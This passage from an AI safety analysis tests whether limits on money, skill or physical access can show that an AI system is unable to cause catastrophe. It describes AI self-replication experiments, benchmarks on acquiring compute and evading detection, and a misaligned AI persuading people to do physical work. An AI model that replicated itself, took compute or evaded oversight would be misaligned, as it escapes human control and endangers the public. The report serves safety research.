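| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | $44–70 million | $44–70 billion |

A million copies of the larger model would need two million H100s. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million. Compute is therefore the limit on running that many copies, whether the system rents it or takes it.

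These figures overstate the cost per agent, because one machine can often serve several agents at once. But they are for fairly small models, and a copy of a frontier model would probably need more hardware. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an estimate that accounts for both, in which the memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. One per cent of the lower figure would be 330,000 agents. The world has enough hardware for a very large population of agents, so a safety case needs to address how much of it an unauthorised system could get and keep.

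A developer could easily supply such a population itself. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 per cent of its compute. The forecast is speculative, but if it were right, the system would start with those copies, so a limit on what it could acquire would not rule them out.

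It is also unclear how many copies a catastrophe would take. A thousand copies of the smaller model cost about as much as a modest company's payroll, and a million cost as much as a large government programme. Someone who argues that an AI could not afford "a large population" has to say how many copies that means and why fewer would not be enough.

### Floor, ceiling and period

For each of these harms, the acquisition-based claim that E + A(T) < C requires a lower bound on the cost across all routes, an upper bound on what the system can acquire, and a period over which both hold. Most of the available evidence instead gives an upper bound on C or a lower bound on A(T). A historical budget shows that someone managed the task at that price, so C is no higher than the budget, but a cheaper way may exist. An experiment in which an AI system obtains some computing power shows that A(T) is at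 least that much, but a better system, or the same one with better tools, may get more.

Physical constraints can sometimes set a real minimum on the resources an AI needs. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes, and a machine without enough memory can't run them as they are. But that requirement is specific to the model, and a smaller model can sometimes do the same task with less memory. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself successfully in 33 per cent of 48 attempts, compared with 19 per cent of 47 for the larger model. With so few attempts, the difference may be partly luck, but the smaller model clearly did not need the larger model's hardware to perform at a similar level.

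A minimum resource requirement is easier to defend for fissile production, because it involves processing large amounts of physical material. The claim still needs an argument that no cheaper process exists, and the Manhattan Project's accounts can't show that.

### What evaluations show about the ceiling

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows the clearest trend in the skills relevant to acquiring resources. The institute uses the RepliBench benchmark to test the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, including passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

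The models did best at obtaining money and compute. They struggled with the later steps of copying themselves onto the new hardware and keeping access to it. The institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the test tasks are simplified and a system would have to complete several steps in sequence without detection. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four about 13 per cent of the time. An agent that can try repeatedly will do better, unless its failures alert someone.

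These results show a worrying trend, but they don't establish the most an AI could acquire. A success rate on buying compute doesn't measure how much compute an agent could buy in a month, or how long it would keep it. A safety case would need an estimate in dollars or chip-hours. The institute's tests also cover only models released up to October 2025.

Air and colleagues tested newer models on the whole sequence. They told an agent to break into a server, copy an AI model onto it and start the copy. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81 per cent. OpenAI's models went from 0 per cent for GPT-5 to 33 per cent for GPT-5.4. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their developers keep the weights private, so they copied an open-weight model.

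All these rates exclude attempts in which the model refused, which makes sense for an inability argument because it assumes that the system is trying. With refusals included, GPT-5.4's rate falls to 15 per cent.

In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next attack and no human help after the first instruction. The four machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

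The targets were much easier than real ones. The researchers built each with a single, simple weakness, no defences and a suitable chip, and they gave the agent its address. Few servers on the public internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable, a step they did not test.

That untested step probably matters more than the success rates. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy produced one more each hour, a single copy would become more than a thousand in ten hours, and the copies would soon run out of suitable machines. How far an AI could spread this way therefore depends on how many machines are vulnerable and how quickly their owners respond. It depends little on money, because the AI would steal the compute.

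A frontier system would also have to copy its own weights from its developer's servers or recreate them, and Air and colleagues note that running them may require specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware. These barriers are good evidence that an AI could not secretly run a huge number of copies of itself at full capability. They are weaker evidence that it could not run many copies of a smaller but still capable model, because it could use an open-weight model or train one on its own outputs.

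### Floors that move

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen quickly, because chips have become cheaper for the same performance and better algorithms need fewer calculations. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

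Pilz and colleagues describe two consequences. Under the "access effect", more people can afford a given capability each year. Under the "performance effect", the same budget buys a better model, so the largest investors can stay ahead even as their older capabilities spread. The minimum cost of a model that rivals the best may therefore rise even as the cost of a model of fixed ability falls. According to Epoch AI's summary of its own data, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure went from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

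A safety case has to specify whether the minimum capability an AI needs to cause a harm rises over time or stays fixed. It would rise if the AI had to defeat stronger models working for defenders. But some harms may need only a certain absolute level of ability. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one.

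The cost of running models has been falling too. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach one middling benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then used past cases to estimate the hardware an attacker would need for several digital harms, including disinformation campaigns and voice-cloning fraud. He estimated that ten V100s, an old chip that sells second-hand, would be enough for all of them, and a set would cost thousands of dollars.

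Puri concedes that developers may tune models to benchmarks, and that models this small may not yet be good enough for every campaign he studied. These harms are much smaller than the catastrophes that most safety cases address, but they show how a harm can stop being resource-gated even when the attacker's budget stays the same.

The price of text from a model is a poor guide to how fast these floors fall. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Puri finds that the price per token fell about fifteenfold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4.1, a later model of similar ability on many tests. But Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford study in which agentic coding tasks used 1,000 times more tokens than ordinary coding questions and chat. At a fifteenth of the price per token, a task that uses 1,000 times the tokens still costs about 67 times as much as an ordinary query did at the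 old price.

That comparison is between different jobs, since the agent does more. The relevant figure for a cost floor is the price of completing the same task, which can follow a different trend from the token price. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and greater efficiency.

Neither trend does much to reduce the cost of a physical plant. Almost three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's spending went on plant, and cheaper tokens don't directly make it cheaper to pour concrete or process uranium ore. AI might eventually help to find a cheaper production process or automate construction, but the cost of a plant should fall much more slowly than the cost of running a model.

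The speed matters because it determines how long a safety case remains valid. Let M be the margin, which is the floor divided by everything the system could have, or C/(E + A(T)). Suppose the floor falls by a factor f each year and the system's reachable resources grow by a factor g. The margin then lasts for

ln M / ln(fg) years.

Suppose a harm requires 1,000 times the resources the system could obtain, and the amount it could obtain triples every year. The margin lasts about two years if the requirement falls tenfold each year, and a little over six if it stays fixed. For a harm that depends only on running software, even a thousandfold margin might not outlast the model's successor.

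### Hired labour and persuaded labour

An AI system can do much ordinary office work itself if it has compute. It still needs people for physical work, and it can pay or persuade them to help.

A limit on money also limits hired labour. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, a system with $20,000 could pay for 1,000 hours of work, about half a year for one full-time worker. Employing 10,000 people full-time for a year would cost around $400 million. A system that can't raise billions couldn't hire a workforce the size of the Manhattan Project's.

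People an AI has persuaded may work for free, so a lack of money would not limit this labour. Its amount depends on how many people the system can talk to, what share of them agree to help and how much each is willing to do. As an invented example, suppose a system talks to ten million people and one in 10,000 gives it ten hours of unpaid help. It would then have 10,000 hours of labour, ten times what its $20,000 could buy at $20 an hour. A very low success rate can therefore still produce a useful workforce when the audience is large.

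Compute isn't much of a limit on persuasion either. The UK AI Security Institute found that larger models changed people's political attitudes more in conversation, but that training models to persuade made more difference than size. Small open models trained this way could rival much larger ones. Puri cites an experiment in which a model with only 7 billion parameters was more persuasive on politics than a human control group.

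Changing someone's answer in a survey is much easier than getting them to do a week's work, especially if the work looks suspicious. Whether they agree to do it might depend more on their attachment to the AI than on the quality of its arguments. In the institute's survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33 per cent had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. These figures indicate how many people have some kind of personal relationship with AI, but they don't show that any of them would follow its instructions.

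Volunteers can leave at any time, and each one might report the project, so an AI could more plausibly persuade a few hundred people to run small errands than thousands to build and operate a plutonium plant for years. A limit on money therefore probably does limit the labour available for producing fissile material, unless the AI persuades a government with its own workforce. If a harm needs only scattered hours of help, the safety case would need a separate estimate of how many people the AI could reach and how many of them would agree to help.

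## Which harms are limited by expertise, and what changes when the AI supplies it?

A plutonium plant takes thousands of workers and more money than most organisations have, but some weapons take neither. If a trained person could make such a weapon with ordinary savings, lack of knowledge is what stops everyone else, so limiting an AI system's income does little to reduce the danger.

A skill-gated harm is one limited by expertise. An AI model picks up its expertise in training, so identity checks and fraud teams can't withhold it. If an expert needs only $5,000 to cause the harm, limiting an AI to $20,000 protects people no better than limiting it to $1 million.

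### Cheap for an expert

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, applies this reasoning to chemical and biological weapons. A tripwire is a capability that, once a model has it, should oblige the developer to put strong safeguards in place, even if that delays a release. Karnofsky's case for a tripwire on "basic" weapons, meaning known types rather than new ones, has four steps:

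1. Someone with the relevant expertise and experience could plausibly produce and release some of these weapons on a modest budget, without any particularly hard-to-obtain materials.
2. Only a small percentage of people have that expertise, and even fewer also want to use it this way.
3. An expert might be able to guide a relative novice through the work remotely, by exchanging messages, pictures and video.
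4. An AI model as good as the expert could give the same guidance to anyone with access to it.

An AI therefore crosses the tripwire if it can advise a college-educated person with moderate time and money as well as a human expert could, giving that person a substantial chance of success.

The first step makes a money limit nearly irrelevant. The third is the least certain, and Karnofsky presents it as a possibility that other people were still testing. He also accepts that society could contain the risk by restricting materials tightly enough, which would make the harm access-gated.

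The skill gate can matter much more than the money gate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 people would use such a weapon if they could, half of them could pay for it, and one in 10,000 has the expertise. If these traits are independent, the expected number of people able to do it is 10,000 × ½ × 1/10,000 = 0.5. If an AI adviser lets one novice in ten succeed, the expected number rises to 10,000 × ½ × 1/10 = 500. Doubling the price so that only a quarter could pay would cut this to 250, still 500 times the original figure.

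That calculation is about human misuse. A misaligned AI would already have the expertise but would need to find a person willing to do the physical work. In both cases, the harm requires one expert adviser and one person to do the physical work, and the cost is low.

### A rich group that lacked the know-how

The best-known historical test is Aum Shinrikyo, the wealthy Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent. The cult also tried to develop biological weapons but failed. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls this the most extensive biological weapons programme by any non-state group to date. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman et al., 2012) examines the cult's chemical and biological weapons programmes and the difficulties it ran into, drawing on interviews with key members, some of them in prison or on death row.

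The two programmes had the same leaders and funding, but only the chemical one produced a weapon that worked. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary published by the think tank behind the study, Danzig attributed the difference to the kind of skill involved. Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", he said, whereas someone with appropriate training in chemistry can follow a recipe. More money would probably not have made the biological programme succeed, so money was not what limited it.

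The comparison is imperfect because a biological programme needs a dangerous organism to start from, so a shortage of material could account for part of the failure. Aum is also a single case, which NTI considers important partly because there are so few others. It is good evidence that a rich group can't count on buying know-how, but weaker evidence about how hard the know-how is to get now, since the cult had no online video or AI model to learn from.

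### How much of the know-how is hard to pass on?

Tacit knowledge is the part of a skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If it really can't be written down, a model trained largely on text has had little chance to learn it and has no easy way to teach it.

Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, defends a version of this view in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. He argues that a virologist has to know why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one, and that nobody learns this from a textbook alone. The same article describes results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions of this kind, that count at least partly against his argument. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, novices with AI help scored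 28 per cent, and the latest models on their own scored 55 to 61 per cent.

The novices did much worse than the models they were using, so a model's knowledge doesn't pass automatically to the person asking. Still, if models can answer these questions, much of what people call tacit knowledge must be possible to put into words.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, treats the lack of tacit knowledge and experimental skill as a significant barrier for non-experts. It also describes an analysis in which researchers argue that others have overstated this barrier. They found that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. However, a written test can't show whether a beginner could physically carry out that guidance.

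### The randomised trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test of whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work in biology. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. From June to August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

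Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

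| Outcome | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, participants who met the attendance requirement | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main outcome, the group with AI did very slightly worse, a difference well within what chance would produce. On cell culture, it succeeded more often and finished about six days sooner, but the difference in success rates was statistically significant only among participants who met the attendance requirement. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

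Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is wide enough that AI could reduce a novice's chances by about a quarter or multiply them by more than two and a half. The estimate for completing the whole core sequence was 1.32, with a similarly wide interval.

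The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual rates, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Its null result is therefore decent evidence against the large benefit many people expected, but it can't rule out a doubling.

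### Why most of the novices failed

The details suggest that a lack of tacit knowledge only partly explains why participants failed. Cell culture was the task that specialists expected to be hard because it relies on manual technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which suggests that video can teach a fair amount of hands-on skill.

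The DNA assembly task went much worse than planned. The models often got ordinary explicit knowledge wrong, producing incorrect sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This matters for how long the result will hold, because better models can remove the barrier of incorrect advice, but any lack of manual skill would remain.

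The trial had no third group with a human expert on call, so it can't show whether the novices were limited by the quality of the models' advice in mid-2025 or by remote advice itself. Karnofsky had suggested a study in which an expert advises novices remotely, as a future AI might. The limit would be the models' advice if novices with an expert adviser succeeded, and remote advice itself if they also failed.

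### What the result shows about later models

The trial reflects AI at one point in time. One of its co-authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models launched while it was running. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in how to use AI and couldn't study the tasks outside the sessions, and 40 per cent of those with AI access never uploaded an image to the models. A determined person with more time and better tools might get more out of the same models.

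Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be in reality. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. The success rate for novices with AI outside the trial could therefore be higher or lower than 5.2 per cent.

Most of the published evidence on newer models comes from tasks that involve no laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The models in that study were from the same period as those in the trial, so the gap between 4.16 and the trial's 1.42 is better evidence of a difference between computer tasks and laboratory work than of progress since the trial.

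*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with the help of either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Reviewers checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to work in a laboratory, but nobody tested the plans. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, while also citing its small sample and a significant outlier. Both are reasons to draw no conclusion at all. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models but has not reported any results.

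Even a clear increase in novices' success wouldn't increase attacks proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That seems plausible, since someone who learns the technique still needs the intention and the materials.

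### When the AI does the work itself

Someone has to carry out the model's advice in a laboratory, but the model can act on a computer network itself, so tests can measure its skill there directly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". The attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

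A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts; the earlier version had never completed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in 3 of 10. Because there were only ten attempts each, luck could explain part of the rise from three to six, but not the change since 2024, when the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Later in the year, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full 32-step simulation in AISI's tests.

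The simulation is easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off alarms doesn't count against the model. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has network access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos can do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This may be a fair criticism of Anthropic's marketing, but it doesn't support an inability argument, since it means at least two companies' models have the skill.

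### The Astra classification

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
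- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI based its decision on benchmarks and on tests led by human experts. In those tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Three weeks earlier OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out this level.

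An outside test gives a somewhat more limited picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a security company that worked with OpenAI, set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no flaws planted in advance:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 challenges overall, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular considers Astra a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, because the two companies tested different systems and may define "hardened" differently.

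Irregular also tested the ability to avoid detection, on which Astra scored 52 per cent and its predecessor 51. This could be the more important score for an AI acting against its developer's wishes, because a real intrusion may achieve little if defenders notice it early.

Cyber skill alone might not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky included two cyber tripwires in his list but thought the case for extreme damage was weaker for cyberattacks than for some other threats. One of his reference points is the 2017 NotPetya attack, which by one estimate caused $10 billion in damage. He considers it possible that attacks could disable power or water across a country. Such attacks could do far more harm, but there is little history from which to estimate their effects.

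### From a skill gate to another gate

Once a model has the skill a harm requires, skill no longer limits that model, and some other input becomes the gate. For work that the model can do remotely, the next input is compute. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the expected cost of a success is

c / p.

AISI's figures suggest that c is small. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These models got less far than Mythos Preview, for which AISI gives no price. If a Mythos run cost ten times as much as an Opus run, then at 6 successes in 10, each success would cost $850 / 0.6, or about $1,400. A human expert paid $2,000 for an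 eight-hour day would cost $5,000 for the same 20 hours of work. An AI limited to $20,000 could afford about fourteen successes with Mythos.

The threshold is low only while p is reasonably high. Against a well-defended target, p might be one in a thousand, which would raise the expected cost to $850,000, assuming the failures didn't alert anyone. A $20,000 limit would again be a serious obstacle, but only because the model was bad at the task, and nobody can know that without testing the model.

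When an AI supplies the expertise for laboratory work, the remaining limits are labour and materials. The AI has to find someone to do the physical work, and that person needs materials that the AI can't send over the internet. The work takes far less labour than a plutonium plant. The trial suggests that a novice would probably fail, though about one in twenty such volunteers would finish the stand-in tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. A trained biologist would be more likely to succeed but much harder to recruit. So as long as practical know-how remains a barrier, part of the skill gate moves from the AI to the person who helps it.

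### Why only capability tests can set the limit

When a skill-gated harm costs little money, an estimate of how much an AI could earn or steal can't support a safety argument. The developer has to show through testing that the model lacks the skill.

The proxy tasks in an inability argument are usually easier than causing the harm they stand for, so the developer learns little when a model passes them. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes those, no practical test can show that it lacks the capability, and he argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

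Testing how much an AI helps experts may matter more than testing how much it helps novices, because experts start closer to success. It is also harder because, as the METR article notes, expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Karnofsky mentions one precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists fresh from their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. The experiment tested only the skill gate, and the Manhattan Project's accounts show that the expensive part of a nuclear weapon is its material.

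Tests also tend to understate what a model can do. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. On shorter tasks, AISI usually caps attempts at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and accepts that this lowers the scores. A failed test is therefore evidence of inability only up to the amount of compute the testers allowed, and an AI that could buy more might succeed.

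The results go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview a month apart under the same name, so a safety case has to specify which version it covers. The problem is worse for laboratory trials. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and, according to METR, took a team of four more than a year. By then, developers had replaced the models it tested.

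OpenAI has already given up the inability argument for Astra in cybersecurity. The company relies instead on training the model to refuse harmful requests and stay within its authorised scope, on monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and on restricting the most advanced features to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tried to trick the model in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor or withdraw copies that people have downloaded, and AISI found that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the closed ones.

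## Which harms are limited by physical access or controlled materials?

Physical access can mean entry to a place, possession of a controlled material, or a body that can act on site. An actor can have one of these without the others. For example, a courier has a body but no key to the vault, and a guard who has the key may not know how to use what is inside.

Karnofsky pictures near-future AI as a remote worker that can write code, make plans and talk to people online but can't do tasks that depend on physical presence. If that's right, almost no AI system has physical access of its own. How much this limits the harm it could do depends on whether it could get a person or a machine to supply that access.

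### The Nth Country Experiment

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, because building one requires both knowledge and a closely guarded material. The Nth Country Experiment, which Karnofsky cites as a precedent for difficult capability tests, concerned the knowledge. Lawrence Livermore began it in 1964 with two young physicists, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, and they communicated with their oversight committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression.

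The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It ended in spring 1967, after about three person-years, with a design and a "hypothetical test". A State Department notice called the design workable. Decades later, one of the physicists recalled that James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, had told them the design would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

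The public evidence for that success is thin. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, notes that censors removed the parts of the report that would show whether the design worked. In the surviving fragments, Livermore's reviewers say that their own calculations disagreed with two of the designers' figures, and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein thinks it is misleading to cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design, though he doesn't claim the design failed. The physicists also weren't typical, since Frank put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

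Even if the design was sound, nobody had to obtain plutonium or build anything. The report's cost appendix listed plutonium production as the main expense, at about $60 million for the plant and $10 million a year to run it.

### Is the material the only obstacle?

Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, told Canadian parliamentarians that no plausible terrorist group could make highly enriched uranium or plutonium, according to openparliament.ca. A group would therefore have to get the material from an existing stock. Bunn thought a well-organised group that had the material could plausibly make a crude weapon.

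In *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn and Wier (2005) argue that people who dismiss the threat confuse producing nuclear material with making a bomb from it. Iraq spent billions of dollars, mainly on producing the material. The CIA estimated that with stolen material from abroad, Iraq could have made a bomb in months rather than years. They also cite a 1977 study in which the US Office of Technology Assessment judged that a small group with no access to classified literature could possibly build a crude device, with equipment costing a fraction of a million dollars.

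A later estimate is higher but still modest. Waterman (2006), in *No Real Terror A Bomb Threat*, reports that two American nuclear scientists, Zimmerman and Lewis, put the cost at under $10 million for a skilled team that already had the uranium. They called getting enough material "the most important obstacle".

Bunn and Wier call building a nuclear weapon a great challenge, as is getting the material, but they caution against relying too much on that difficulty. In *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (2006), they see "few grounds for confidence" that a highly capable group with enough material would fail. They are less careful about the Nth Country Experiment. Their 2005 article presents it as having produced a workable bomb design, but the censored record doesn't support that much certainty.

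Other specialists think a terrorist group would be unable to build a nuclear bomb even if it had the material. John Mueller, a political scientist, collects their arguments in the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism*. Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, concluded that the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". Stephen Younger, who once ran nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, found it far-fetched that an isolated group with poor tools and unreliable electricity could do it.

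Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a non-proliferation researcher, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the focus on material neglects tacit knowledge. Soviet scientists had trouble reproducing the American bomb from information that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave them, and the British struggled even though some of their scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. These cases are weaker evidence about terrorist groups, because governments want reliable weapons and a terrorist group might settle for a crude one. That objection doesn't apply to Wirz and Egger, who assessed what a terrorist group could do.

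The two sides are partly answering different questions. Mueller asks how likely a nuclear terrorist attack is, and he may well be right that it is very unlikely. Wier and Bunn ask whether anyone could be confident that a capable group with the material would fail. A safety case requires that kind of confidence, so it should rest mainly on keeping the material out of reach and treat the difficulty of construction as an extra margin of unknown size. That margin may be smaller for an AI system than for a terrorist group if the AI can do the design work, but it would still need people with practical skill to build the device.

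### How well has control of the material worked?

Thieves have taken weapons-usable material several times. Bunn and Wier counted 18 seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium that the governments involved had confirmed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. In 1992 a worker at a fuel plant stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts. The plant's accounting system wrote off the losses as normal waste, and no alarm went off. As of 2005, some 130 civilian research reactors still used highly enriched uranium as fuel, and many had no more protection than a night watchman and a chain-link fence.

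The quantities known to have been stolen are more reassuring. According to Mueller, all known thefts of highly enriched uranium add up to less than 16 pounds, well short of what he thinks a crude bomb would take. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes an analysis of 183 trafficking cases in the former Soviet Union between 2001 and 2006. Ten involved highly enriched uranium, and only three of those involved weapon-grade material, in amounts of 5, 100 and 170 grams. Most sellers started without a buyer, and the police usually caught them while they were looking for one.

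These records probably understate the thieves' competence, since a thief who already had a buyer would be harder to catch and might never appear in the data. Bunn and Wier observe that thieves and buyers seem to have had trouble connecting in the past, but they doubt that this will last. An AI wouldn't need a body to try to find and persuade people, so a safety case shouldn't count on thieves and buyers failing to meet.

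Newer figures cover a much wider range of material. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News (2026) reports that the IAEA recorded 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. About 55 per cent of the thefts happened during transport, and the share rose to nearly 70 per cent over the past decade, which suggests that control is weakest when material leaves a guarded site. The count is a poor guide to how many bombs anyone could make, because it includes radioactive material that could never fuel a nuclear explosion.

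### Stuxnet and isolated computers

A computer system can also have a physical gate if its operators keep it off outside networks. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the software had to get in through people or equipment that entered the site. Accounts differ about who carried it in and whether they knew they were doing so.

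The attackers needed great technical skill, but no amount of remote skill would have been enough without that entry. A technician who unknowingly carried an infected device past the guards would count for almost nothing in Rodriguez and colleagues' cost estimates. Karnofsky's tripwire for general cyber capability covers only remote operations, and excludes close-access attacks and the recruitment of insiders.

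Isolating a computer from networks protects it less well than a vault protects uranium. Someone may carry malicious software into a building without knowing it, and an inventory would not reveal the breach because nothing is missing. The protection also lasts only as long as the operator tolerates the inconvenience. Connecting the system to the internet for remote maintenance would turn an access-gated attack into one that depends mainly on skill.

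### Screening orders for DNA

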